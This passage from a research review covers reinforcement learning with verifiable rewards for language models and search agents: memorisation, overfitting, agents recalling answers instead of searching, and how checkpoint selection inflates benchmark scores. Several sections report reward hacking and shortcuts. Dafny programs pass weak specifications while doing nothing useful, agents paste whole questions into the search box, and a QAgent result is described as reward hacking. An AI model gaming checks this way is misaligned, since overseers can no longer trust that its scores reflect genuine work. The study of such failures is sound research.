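Wu and colleagues measured each model's existing ability by whether it could solve a problem in several attempts. Training on one question helped only where that ability was high, while the full training set helped everywhere. Qwen had probably seen some MATH500 problems in pretraining, but Wu and colleagues found no sign that it had seen problems from Operation, where training on one question helped too. Much of the gain on Operation also required no information about correct answers, since even random rewards raised Qwen's score there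 to 53.6%.

The SynLogic rows are weaker evidence against one-question training than they appear, because the model's initial accuracy on the selected puzzle was zero, so training began without any signal. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with puzzles that Qwen solved in one or five of 16 attempts. The model learned each within a few dozen steps and also improved on new puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. Such an improvement has little effect on the total score, since even a perfect score on one type adds less than three points if all 35 types count equally. A single puzzle can therefore improve a model's performance on new puzzles of its type, provided that the model sometimes solves it.

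Varying the number of questions while keeping the amount of training fixed gives a more direct comparison with QAit. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on between 8 and 2,048 questions, repeating the smaller sets to fill the same batch of 64. They recorded the step at which training reward reached 99% of its highest value, and how much performance on new questions had improved by then.

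With eight mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach that level and gained 29.7 points on MATH500 in that time. Llama-3.2-3B took only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. For Qwen models on mathematics and science, the number of questions made almost no difference to final test scores. Llama needed at least 512 questions to generalise well, and QAit's REINFORCE agent had also done worse with small sets. On graph problems, which are rare in pretraining text, the number of questions affected Qwen's scores too, so model family alone doesn't explain the difference.

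Two further findings suggest that Llama was memorising. Rahman and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, and Llama's correct answers to mathematics questions failed this test much more often than Qwen's. When they replaced up to 90% of the training answers with wrong ones, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast as before, much as agents in Zhang and colleagues' mazes could learn arbitrary rewards. But Llama's gain of 10.8 points shows that a model can memorise and still improve somewhat on new questions.

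Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics questions. After reward levelled off, the models gained at most 1.5 more points on MATH500, while Wang and colleagues found larger gains at that stage. The objective Rahman and colleagues give has no entropy bonus, which could explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues saw little late improvement without one. The two teams also measured the start of this stage differently.

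The best evidence that earlier training causes these differences comes from an experiment that varied it. Rahman and colleagues started with the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and trained some copies on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then used supervised learning on 43,500 problems, showing some copies the full reasoning and others only the final solution. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on eight questions. This substantially improved only the copies that had already studied the 43,500 problems with full reasoning, and among those, the copies trained on the additional mathematical text gained most.

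A model's existing ability also limits how much it gains from RLVR in other tasks. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters could not reason through questions about cause and probability before or after RLVR. Models with at least 7 billion parameters improved, and on two of three question types they generalised better than models trained by supervised learning to answer directly.

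The mix of difficulty in a question set can matter more than the number of questions when training is short. *Learning from Less* (2026) compared sets of counting problems under a fixed budget of 300 steps. Small sets of mixed difficulty beat larger sets of uniform difficulty and were about five times as efficient per question. Adding more mixed questions worsened results within that budget, possibly because a larger set needs more steps. A mixed set is more likely to include questions that the model solves only part of the time, which are the ones that give GRPO a signal.

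### Overfitting when there are many questions

Pretrained models can overfit even when they train on thousands of questions. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. For the first five passes, accuracy rose on both the training questions and the MATH500 test questions. Over the next 15, training accuracy rose from 68.7% to 77.1% while MATH500 accuracy stayed at about 72%. This 8.4-point training gain without a test gain is more informative than the size of the gap between the two scores, because training accuracy was below MATH500 accuracy at the fifth pass.

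By the end, questions that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 64.3% of the training weight, up from 16.0%. Further practice on them was harmful. Chen and colleagues measured pass@$k$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. On two harder benchmarks, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth training passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model was concentrating on its most frequent solutions and losing others that had occasionally worked.

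Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for the part of the training that improves the training score without helping on new questions. Reinforcement learning changes each layer's matrix of weights by some amount $\Delta W$. Any such change can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{T} + \cdots$$

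Each term has *rank 1*, which means all its rows are multiples of a single row. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, one term needs about 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Every ten training steps, Ye and colleagues kept only the first term, added it to the original model and continued from there.

Ye and colleagues compared *periodic rank-1 substitution* with ordinary GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With both a Qwen and a Llama model, ordinary GRPO earned much higher training rewards but was only marginally more accurate on the test set. Most of the extra training reward therefore came from changes that did not help on new puzzles. They call this implicit reward overfitting.

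That conclusion is plausible but needs a further check. Training rewards come from responses sampled while the model is changing, and the substitution interrupts one model's training every ten steps. Testing both finished models on the training and test puzzles under identical conditions would show more clearly how much each had memorised. The discarded terms also have other uses. When Ye and colleagues made a single substitution in a finished Qwen model, its score for following instructions fell from 78.2% to 74.6%, and its safety test score from 77.4% to 73.2%.

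A model can also do well on new questions without learning the intended procedure. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on lists of lengths not seen in training. One puzzle asks for the longest increasing subsequence of a list. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is its length, 3. When the model was rewarded only for giving the correct length, it soon stopped writing out its reasoning. It gave the correct length more consistently than before, but remained poor at naming the entries in the subsequence.

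Alam and Rastogi then tried to predict the model's answers from simple features of each list, such as its length and how often the numbers rise. These features explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none in the original model's. The trained model had apparently learned rules of thumb for estimating the answer. The rules worked on new lists, so the model wasn't memorising, but they aren't a method for finding the subsequence. A small whole number is much easier to estimate than the wind speed in the sail question. When the model was instead rewarded only for giving the exact entries, the share of puzzles for which its most common sequence was correct rose from about 8% to 42%.

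The results were better on the other puzzle, in which the model must find the largest set of activities that do not overlap in time. Rewarding only the number of activities raised the share of correct sets from 0.4% to 34%, again judged by the model's most common response. With the same reward, a model can therefore learn a useful procedure on one task and mainly a shortcut on another.

Shortcuts can also come from errors in the program that checks the answers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a written specification. The share of programs that earned the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some met weak specifications without doing the intended job. For example, if a specification requires only that the result is never negative,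 a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. This trick works on any new task with the same weakness, so the generalisation gap can be small even when a model relies on it. After Tan removed the flawed tasks and let the model revise its programs in response to the verifier, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

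## Language-model search agents and remembered answers

Search agents are language models trained to query a document collection before they answer. Like QAit's agents, they are supposed to find their evidence first. But they already have many facts from pretraining, so they can correctly answer a question they have never practised without finding any evidence.

### Training on the final answer alone

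A typical test question for search agents is "What song did Paul McCartney write for the performer of Valotte?" An agent can look up who performed *Valotte*, learn that it was Julian Lennon, and then look up the song McCartney wrote for him, "Hey Jude". If it remembers enough about pop music, it can name the song without searching.

Many search agents are trained with a recipe called Search-R1 or a variant of it:

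1. The model reads the question, writes some reasoning and then writes a search query between two markers.
2. A program finds the passages that best match the query, often the top three, and adds them to the text in front of the model.
3. The model searches again or gives a final answer. The episode also ends if the model runs out of turns.
4. The program compares the answer with the stored correct one. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, or an F1 score, which gives partial credit.
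5. GRPO updates the model after several attempts at each question. The update leaves out the retrieved passages because the model did not write them.

The reward does not depend on what the agent retrieved. Suppose the agent attempts the *Valotte* question eight times. In three attempts it finds the evidence and answers correctly, in two it recalls "Hey Jude" after a useless search, and in three it is wrong. All five correct attempts get the same advantage, +0.77, so training reinforces recalling the answer as strongly as finding the evidence.

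As in QAit, two agents with equal accuracy may not search equally well. Suppose one agent finds the evidence for 75% of questions, reads it correctly 80% of the time and never recalls an answer. Its accuracy is 60%. A second agent finds the evidence for only 25% of questions and reads it equally well, but also reaches 60% because it recalls the answers to just over half of the remaining questions. On questions about events after their pretraining, where recall is useless, the first agent would still score 60% but the second would score 20%.

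### Correct answers when the evidence is missing

Accidental gaps in a popular document collection show how often agents earn reward through recall. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in many search-agent experiments lacked 295,331 of the documents that three question sets list as evidence. Evidence was missing for 3,321 of their own 9,000 training questions.

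If the agent depended on that evidence, it would fail those questions every time and learn nothing from them under GRPO. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Search-R1 answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once in eight attempts, and 831 of them every time. The other 866 had both right and wrong attempts, so they affected training. It may therefore have rewarded the agent for recall on nearly a tenth of the training set. This is an upper estimate, because some correct answers could have come from other documents containing the same fact.

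Rewarding these answers seems to have made the agents worse. When Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,321 questions but kept the same incomplete collection, agents trained with each of the four methods tested scored roughly one to four percentage points higher on new questions, despite having a third fewer questions to learn from. Keeping all the questions and adding the missing documents raised scores by two to six points.

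### Training in a fictional world

A more thorough way to stop an agent from relying on pretrained facts is to ask about people who don't exist. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained search agents in a fictional world of 1,000 people, divided into 100 family trees and linked by friendships. A program generates one short article about each person from a template, and the agents search these articles.

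The program also writes the questions, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" Each relationship in a question is a *hop*, and a question can have up to seven. The program finds the correct answers by running a matching query on its own record of the world, so the answers contain no human or language-model errors. Kabra and colleagues left out "how many" questions because an agent can too easily earn reward on them without working out the answer.

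Kabra and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. They ran the training twice for each model. In each run, the model saw about 55,000 questions once each and made eight attempts at each question, with up to ten turns per attempt. The reward for an attempt was the F1 score of its final answer.

Each question appeared only once, but many relied on the same facts. If the average question involves four people, each person appears in about 220 questions. An agent could therefore have memorised the family trees and friendships in the training world and skipped some searches. To test for this, Kabra and colleagues generated a new world of the same size with different people. For every number of hops, the agents' F1 scores there matched their scores on new questions about the training world. Scores were slightly lower in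 a new world with 10,000 people, where similar articles compete in the search results.

This result is very different from QAit's, where training in a single house taught the agents almost nothing about other houses. One reason may be that guessing one name out of 1,000 almost never works, unlike guessing yes or no, so the agent usually has to search to get any reward. Skipping a search brings no extra reward either, because GRPO as used here does not discount later rewards. The models could also already read, write queries and follow instructions before training.

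The agents also improved on questions about the real world, which Kabra and colleagues tested with six sets of questions that require several searches. Average F1 rose from 22.1 to 42.1 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 25.5 to 48.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.5 to 35.1 for Llama and from 19.6 to 30.6 for Phi. Some of this gain may come from correcting format errors, as much of the gain in the mathematics experiments did, since a model that misuses the search markers scores badly however well it reasons. But that can't be the whole explanation for the Qwen models, which also learned to search more on questions with more hops, roughly in proportion to the number of hops. Llama's searches increased with the number of hops and then levelled off, and Phi's did not follow the number of hops at all.

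### The advantage of remembered facts

To measure how much an agent benefits from facts it already knows, Kabra and colleagues used a pair of question sets called SynthWorlds. One set asks about real people, places and things, with two to six hops per question. The other has the same structure of facts and questions but replaces every real name with an invented one. Searching and reasoning should help equally on both, while remembered facts help only on the first. The *knowledge advantage* is the difference between the two scores:

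$$\mathrm{KA} = F_1(\text{real names}) - F_1(\text{invented names})$$

Qwen2.5-3B's knowledge advantage was 8 points before training, 11 points after training on 55,000 questions about real Wikipedia articles, and 0 after training in the fictional world. The standard errors of the underlying scores are about one to two points, so the rise from 8 to 11 could be chance, but the difference between 11 and 0 is much harder to explain that way.

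The table gives F1 scores for all four models before and after fictional training, with real names first and invented names second.

| Model | Before training | Advantage | After fictional training | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 / 9.9 | 7.8 | 34.6 / 34.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 / 15.6 | 8.0 | 39.1 / 40.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 / 3.8 | 4.8 | 30.8 / 27.0 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 / 10.3 | 7.0 | 26.7 / 18.3 | 8.4 |

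Only the two Qwen models lost their advantage after training. Llama's advantage barely changed, and Phi's grew slightly. Phi was also the only model that never learned to search more on harder questions. This fits the idea that it kept relying on remembered answers, but four models are too few to establish the connection.

The Qwen models kept their factual knowledge after training in the fictional world. On PopQA, a set of factual questions used here to test what a model knows from memory, Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.2% before that training and 14.4% after it. But this knowledge no longer gave the model a measurable advantage when it could search.

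A positive knowledge advantage can combine several effects. The agent may skip the search and recite the answer, but knowing that *Valotte* is a Julian Lennon album also helps it write a better second query, and the search program may handle familiar names better than invented ones. To isolate the effect of recalled answers, researchers would have to compare the agent's performance with and without access to the documents, as was done with blindfold baselines for agents in simulated houses.

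Training on real questions still gave better results on the three test sets built from the same 2018 Wikipedia as those questions. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 on them after training on real questions and 52.2 after training in the fictional world. On newer material, training in the fictional world gave better results, mostly because of the invented names. In one pair of training runs, the agent trained on real questions scored 37.6 with real names and 25.1 with invented ones, while the agent trained in the fictional world scored 35.9 and 34.8. On FRAMES, a set of harder questions about real topics, the agent trained on real questions scored 21.3 and the other scored 27.6.

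Kabra and colleagues attribute the difference to remembered facts, but the two training sets also differ in difficulty. The fictional questions have up to seven hops, whereas the real ones come from collections where most questions need one or two. An agent trained on longer chains might do better on FRAMES, where questions need 2 to 15 hops, even if neither agent remembered anything. Training on fictional questions with one or two hops would make the comparison fairer.

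### A shortcut that also works on new questions

Made-up facts prevent an agent from relying on pretraining, but they don't force it to break a question into steps. Kabra and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama on questions with extra conditions, such as a friend "whose hobby is reading" or a person with a particular date of birth. These agents did worse on real-world questions than agents trained on plain chains of relations, although the researchers had expected the harder questions to produce better agents.

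The extra conditions had made the questions easier to search for. If only one person in the collection was born on a certain day, a query containing that date often brought up the right article. The agent could paste the entire question into the search box and get the document it needed, without working out who Alice's parent was or who that parent's friend was.

The agents kept this habit on real questions, where it works badly. In the great majority of cases, they submitted the question word for word as their first search, then tried close paraphrases. On the *Valotte* question, the agent trained with extra conditions made six nearly identical searches. The results mentioned both "Hey Jude" and "Too Late for Goodbyes", one of Lennon's own songs, and the agent chose the wrong one. The agent trained on plain chains looked up the performer first and answered correctly.

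This shortcut works on any new question that contains a rare detail, so it is not memorising. Like the rules of thumb that Alam and Rastogi found, it would not show up in a test on held-out questions from the same generator. To detect such shortcuts, researchers need to read the agent's queries or test the agent on questions where the shortcut fails.

### Repeated training on fewer questions

In the fictional-world experiments, the agents saw each of 55,000 questions only once, so memorising an answer could not help them later in training. The results show that a large and varied set of questions can teach a general way of searching. The experiments did not test whether the same models would memorise ten questions if they practised them many times, or whether memorising them would do any harm.

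Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of repetition when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 9,000 questions five times over, 15,000 three times over, or 45,000 once, keeping training roughly fixed at about 700 steps. They used four training methods. Search-R1 rewards only the final answer, while the other three also assign credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares actions taken in similar situations, Tree-GRPO compares attempts that branch from the same point, and IGPO rewards a search when it raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

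The table shows average accuracy (%) on new questions from the three collections used in training and from two others.

| Method | 9,000 questions, five passes | 15,000 questions, three passes | 45,000 questions, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 43.3 |
| GiGPO | 43.4 | 42.3 | 44.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 41.0 | 35.6 | 43.6 |
| IGPO | 14.6 | 39.6 | 38.6 |

Search-R1 did best with the smallest set, and set size made little difference for GiGPO. IGPO, however, scored 14.6% with the smallest set and 38.6% with the largest. With each of the two smaller sets, at least one method broke down in the second half of training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more varied questions mainly make training more stable and that final performance is comparable across the three sizes, but IGPO's scores don't fit the second conclusion.

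IGPO's low score looks more like a training failure than ordinary memorising, since a pretrained model can memorise a question and still answer others well. IGPO's reward may be especially likely to fail when questions repeat, because a search can hardly make an answer more probable if the agent already remembers it. The reward for searching then shrinks to almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

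Even the smallest of these sets is large compared with those in the earlier experiments. The agent made eight attempts at each question per pass, so it answered each of the 9,000 questions about 40 times, compared with about two million times for the sail question. In most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, performance peaked in the first half of training, so the versions they tested may have trained on each question in only two or three passes. They also don't report accuracy on the training questions, so their generalisation gap can't be compared with QAit's.

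Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used smaller training sets in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in five text environments, including SearchQA, where the agent uses a search tool to answer factual questions. Training on 4,000 questions raised accuracy on 400 test questions from 23.7% to 41.8% for the 3B model and from 31.2% to 46.1% for the 7B model.

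They also trained each model on roughly half of the questions, either the easier or the harder ones. The smaller model scored 36.6% with the easier half and 35.3% with the harder half, at least five points below its score with all 4,000 questions. The larger model scored 40.5% with the easier half but 46.9% with the harder half, slightly more than with the full set. For the larger model, the choice of questions therefore mattered more than their number.

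The smallest sets came from TextCraft, a game about making items from ingredients, which has 444 training tasks. Training on all of them raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on 100 test tasks from 14.5% to 73.9%, and training on just the 209 harder ones raised it to 72.3%. A pretrained agent can thus learn a lot from a couple of hundred tasks, as GATA and REINFORCE did in some text games. But TextCraft has no documents to search and no factual answers to recall, and Xi and colleagues don't report training accuracy for any of these sets.

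A direct test for search agents would be to train copies of the same model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 questions for an equal number of steps, then report each copy's accuracy on the training questions and on new ones. Running each trained agent again without the search tool would show how many of the training answers it had memorised. If the questions were about fictional facts, any correct answer the agent gave without searching would have to come from this training rather than from pretraining.

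### Finding the text and using it

A search agent can also improve its score by getting better at using whatever text it finds. In *QAgent*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tracked how well a 3-billion-parameter agent found information and how well it used it during Search-R1 training. Both abilities improved early in training, but later the agent earned its additional reward mainly by using information better. Jiang and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking when the agent's job is to supply documents to another program, meaning that the score rises without the improvement its designers wanted.

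One experiment tested how useful the Search-R1 agent's documents were to another model by giving them to a *frozen reader*, a language model that receives no further training. The agent's average accuracy over five question sets was 28.9% when it answered for itself, and 24.6% when a frozen reader of the same size answered from its documents. The agent's advantage of about four percentage points could include recalled facts as well as better reading, because the agent may know an answer that its documents do not contain.

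To shift the emphasis back to searching, Jiang and colleagues added a second stage of training with a different reward:

$$R = \mathrm{EM}(\text{frozen reader's answer}) + 0.5 \times \mathrm{Hit}$$

The first term is 1 if the frozen reader's answer contains the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. Hit is 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the agent's attempt. When the 3-billion-parameter reader answered from the agent's documents, its average accuracy rose from 26.6% after the first stage to 29.2% after the second. When Jiang and colleagues gave the agent a fixed passage to read, it did worse after the second stage than before, so its searching had improved while its reading had got worse. Some of the improvement in searching might come just from the extra training, since they don't report a comparison that continued the first stage for equally long.

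The new reward doesn't fully exclude memory either. The frozen reader answers 17.0% of the questions correctly with no documents, so the agent can earn some reward even when its search fails. The agent can also earn the Hit term by writing a remembered answer itself. Fictional questions would prevent both, and they could be combined with the new reward.

Zhao and colleagues found more direct evidence that rewarding the final answer does not necessarily improve searching. They took partly completed searches by trained agents and had the untrained model write the next query from the same point. The Search-R1 agent's queries retrieved 37.2% of the supporting documents, while the untrained model's retrieved 41.7%, though fewer of the trained agent's results repeated documents it had already seen (4.2% against 7.9%). The agent trained with GiGPO retrieved more of the supporting documents than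 the untrained model (49.6% against 40.0%), but more of its results were repeats.

Unlike QA-DQN, which had a separate reader, Search-R1 trains a single model both to search and to answer, and rewards it only for the final answer. When the answers improve, researchers therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the model has become better at searching or at answering.

### Harder tasks and different environments

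Several recent studies test whether language-model agents can transfer what they learn to harder tasks or to entirely different environments. An agent may fail these tests because it lacks the relevant experience, so failure is not evidence of memorising.

Agents often transfer well to harder tasks in the same environment. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them before training. Training the model only on easy tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 21.4% to 89.7% in ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores by typing commands. However, ALFWorld's test has leaks, which the next section describes.

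Accuracy improved much less on SearchQA. Training on easy questions raised accuracy on hard ones from 10.4% to 21.1%, and training on hard questions raised it to 27.0%. Xi and colleagues used another language model to classify the errors of agents trained and tested on SearchQA, and it attributed 23.8% of the errors to guessing or making up facts instead of searching. This figure covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out lucky guesses and correct recollections, and the agents may have answered from memory more often than it suggests.

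Transfer between environments was far weaker. Training in one environment raised scores there by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one, but raised scores in the other four environments by an average of only about 3 points for both. Transfer was much better between some pairs of environments because they share a skill. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, since both tasks involve writing short queries and finding details in the results. But it lowered that model's ALFWorld score from 26.6% to 16.8%.

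Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training in one environment can lower a model's scores in others, whereas Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and simulated science experiments. One version of the model had first been trained on example runs from all of these except Sokoban. Training it further in any one environment lowered its score in each of the other three. After training in ALFWorld, for instance, its WebShop score dropped from 38.3% to 30.5%.

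The different starting points may explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' model had already trained in WebShop, so it had WebShop skills to lose, while Xi and colleagues started from general-purpose models that had not yet trained in any of their environments. The two groups also used different model families and different tasks.

Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by adding irrelevant text to what the agent observed during training. An agent in ALFWorld might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor is showing a page from an online shop. With this change, an agent trained in WebShop scored 25.8% in ALFWorld instead of 17.0%, and improved by almost the same amount in WebShop. Chaudhury and colleagues had helped their text-game agents by deleting irrelevant words instead. Both methods make it harder for an agent to rely on details that happen to accompany success in training.

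Another approach trains the agent to learn from its own failures. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give an agent up to three attempts at a task and have it write notes on what went wrong before each retry. Rewards from later attempts also count towards earlier ones, so an early attempt that fails but reveals something useful can still earn credit. They report that agents trained this way do better on harder and unfamiliar tasks than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The notes give the agent a record of what it has already tried, which Ghosh and colleagues' image-naming agent lacked.

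## How checkpoint selection and flawed held-out sets distort the results

An agent's published score on new questions depends partly on which trained version researchers test, how many questions they use and where those questions come from. In QAit, these choices can move a score by a few points. The effect is larger for some language models, because the test questions were already in their training data or because the models could succeed without reading the evidence.

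### Which version to test

Researchers usually repeat a training run with several random seeds, which determine the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training. Yuan and colleagues trained each QAit agent with three seeds and tested the run with the highest training accuracy. This rule doesn't inflate the test score, because the test questions aren't used to choose the run. But with few training houses, the run with the highest training accuracy may simply have memorised the most, and the rule can pass over a run that searches better.

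QAit's results suggest that training accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on new questions. Yuan and colleagues published test scores only for the chosen seeds, but training and test accuracy can be compared across their three algorithms. On fixed-map existence questions, the algorithms' training accuracies differ at five training-set sizes. The algorithm with the highest training accuracy also did best on new questions at only one of these sizes, while the algorithm with the lowest did best at three. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. On attribute questions with one or two houses, every agent reached 100% in training, so training accuracy could not be used to choose between them.

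For iMRC, Yuan and colleagues chose the version with the best F1 score on a validation (or development) set and then tested it. This is the usual practice, and it favours versions that do well on new questions.

In the one-question experiments, Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps for up to 2,000 steps, or about 100 checkpoints per run. For their headline scores, they chose the checkpoint with the best average on six mathematics benchmarks and reported its scores on those same benchmarks. In some comparisons they chose the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately, which raises the scores further. On MATH500, this selection raises the score from 73.6% to 74.4% after training on the geometry question, and from 73.6% to 75.2% after training on 1,209 questions.

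They also used ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, to test the checkpoints with the best mathematics average. The checkpoints were not chosen by their ARC scores, so selection did not inflate those scores. After training on the geometry question, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 55.8% on ARC's easier part and from 30.2% to 33.4% on its harder part. The easier part has about 2,380 test questions, so a rise of 7.8 points is very unlikely to be chance. The smaller rise on the harder part, which has about 1,170 questions, is less certain. Better formatting could account for some of both rises.

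### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose that $K$ checkpoints all have the same true accuracy $p$, and a researcher tests each on the same $n$ development questions. Each score differs from $p$ by a random error whose typical size, the standard error, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true accuracy of 60% and 100 questions, this is 4.9 points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy by an average of

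$$\text{inflation} \approx m_K\,\sigma$$

where $m_K$ is the average value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 checkpoints, $m_K$ is about 1.87, so the winner looks about 9 points too good. The researcher would report an accuracy of about 69% for a model that is right 60% of the time.

Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same questions right, so their errors are not independent. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, each can be split into a shared part and a part of its own:

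$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,W_i\right)$$

Here $Z$ and all the $W_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part $Z$ moves every checkpoint's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint is selected, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts produce inflation, which becomes $m_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.8, the inflation falls from 9 points to about 4.

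The table gives the inflation in percentage points when the true accuracy is 60%.

| Checkpoints | 100 questions, independent | 100 questions, correlation 0.8 | 500 questions, independent | 500 questions, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 12.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The same calculation roughly estimates the inflation in Wang and colleagues' headline scores. The standard error of their six-benchmark average is at most about 2.1 points, so choosing among 100 checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8 would add about 2.3 points. The correlation is a guess, and neighbouring checkpoints may be more alike than that. Inflation of this size is far too small to explain the rise from 17.6% to 35.7%. But it is much larger than the 0.2-point difference between training on one question and training on 1,209,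 so that comparison shows only that the two results are close.

Selection also weakens the evidence that the model kept improving after it had solved the sail question. The average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, but Wang and colleagues chose step 1,540 for its high average. Selection could account for perhaps half of that rise or more. The 9.9-point rise on the geometry question is too large for selection to explain.

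Wang and colleagues found that the untrained model scores 36.0% on MATH500 as downloaded but 39.6% when their training program saves it before training, because the program stores numbers at a higher precision. They used the lower score as the baseline, so about 3.6 points of the reported 37.6-point gain may not come from training.

### The real benefit of stopping early

Choosing a checkpoint can also find a better model. In Coin Collector's hard games, the test reward fell while the training reward was still rising, so an earlier checkpoint was the better agent. To separate this benefit from the inflation, suppose that the checkpoints' true accuracies vary with standard deviation $\tau$, and let $s = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ be the part of the noise that affects the choice. If both are roughly normal, the winner's lead over the average checkpoint divides into

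$$\text{real gain} = \frac{m_K\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{m_K\,s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

If the true accuracies of 20 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the checkpoints are tested on 100 questions with a correlation of 0.8, then $s$ is about 2.2 points. The top-scoring checkpoint is expected to score 6.9 points above the average on the development set. Of these, 4.5 points are real and would reappear on a fresh test set, while 2.4 would vanish. If all the checkpoints were equally good, the whole lead would be sampling noise.

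So it makes sense to use the development score to choose a checkpoint and then discard the score. Choosing by training accuracy loses most of this benefit when an agent overfits, because training accuracy usually keeps rising and so favours late checkpoints.

### Chance in QAit's test scores

QAit's test sets have 500 questions each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. The ten-house agent scored 51.8%, and its 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors in each direction, runs from 47.4% to 56.2%.

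The best of the 33 held-out attribute scores that Yuan and colleagues report for agents across both kinds of map is 54.4%, by Double DQN on random maps. If 33 agents had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 54.6% on average. Taken alone, 54.4% might look like weak evidence of learning, because it is almost two standard errors above 50%. Together, the 33 scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, no more than guessing would produce.

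Their average is 51.2%, and a bias towards one answer could explain why it is slightly above 50%. By Toledo and colleagues' count, an agent that always answers no scores 51.6% on the fixed-map attribute set. The best fixed-map score, 53.4%, is less than one standard error above that.

Small differences between algorithms are equally uncertain. Yuan and colleagues note that Rainbow sometimes did better than the other methods with unlimited games. On fixed-map existence questions, Rainbow scored 69.2% and DQN scored 66.2%. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that 3-point difference is also about 3 points. A larger test set would have been easy to make, since the generator can produce unlimited houses. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be half a point.

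### Benchmarks with thirty questions

Tests for language models are often much smaller. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions and the 2023 AMC set, from another school competition, has 40, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points on the AIME and 2.5 on the AMC. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample the answers. Scores on the two tests varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten seeds on benchmarks of this size.

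These seeds affect only the testing of a finished model, unlike QAit's, which produced separately trained agents. Averaging over them reduces just part of the uncertainty. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly. If it answers each of $n$ questions $S$ times, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q_i)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(q_i(1-q_i)\big)}{nS}$$

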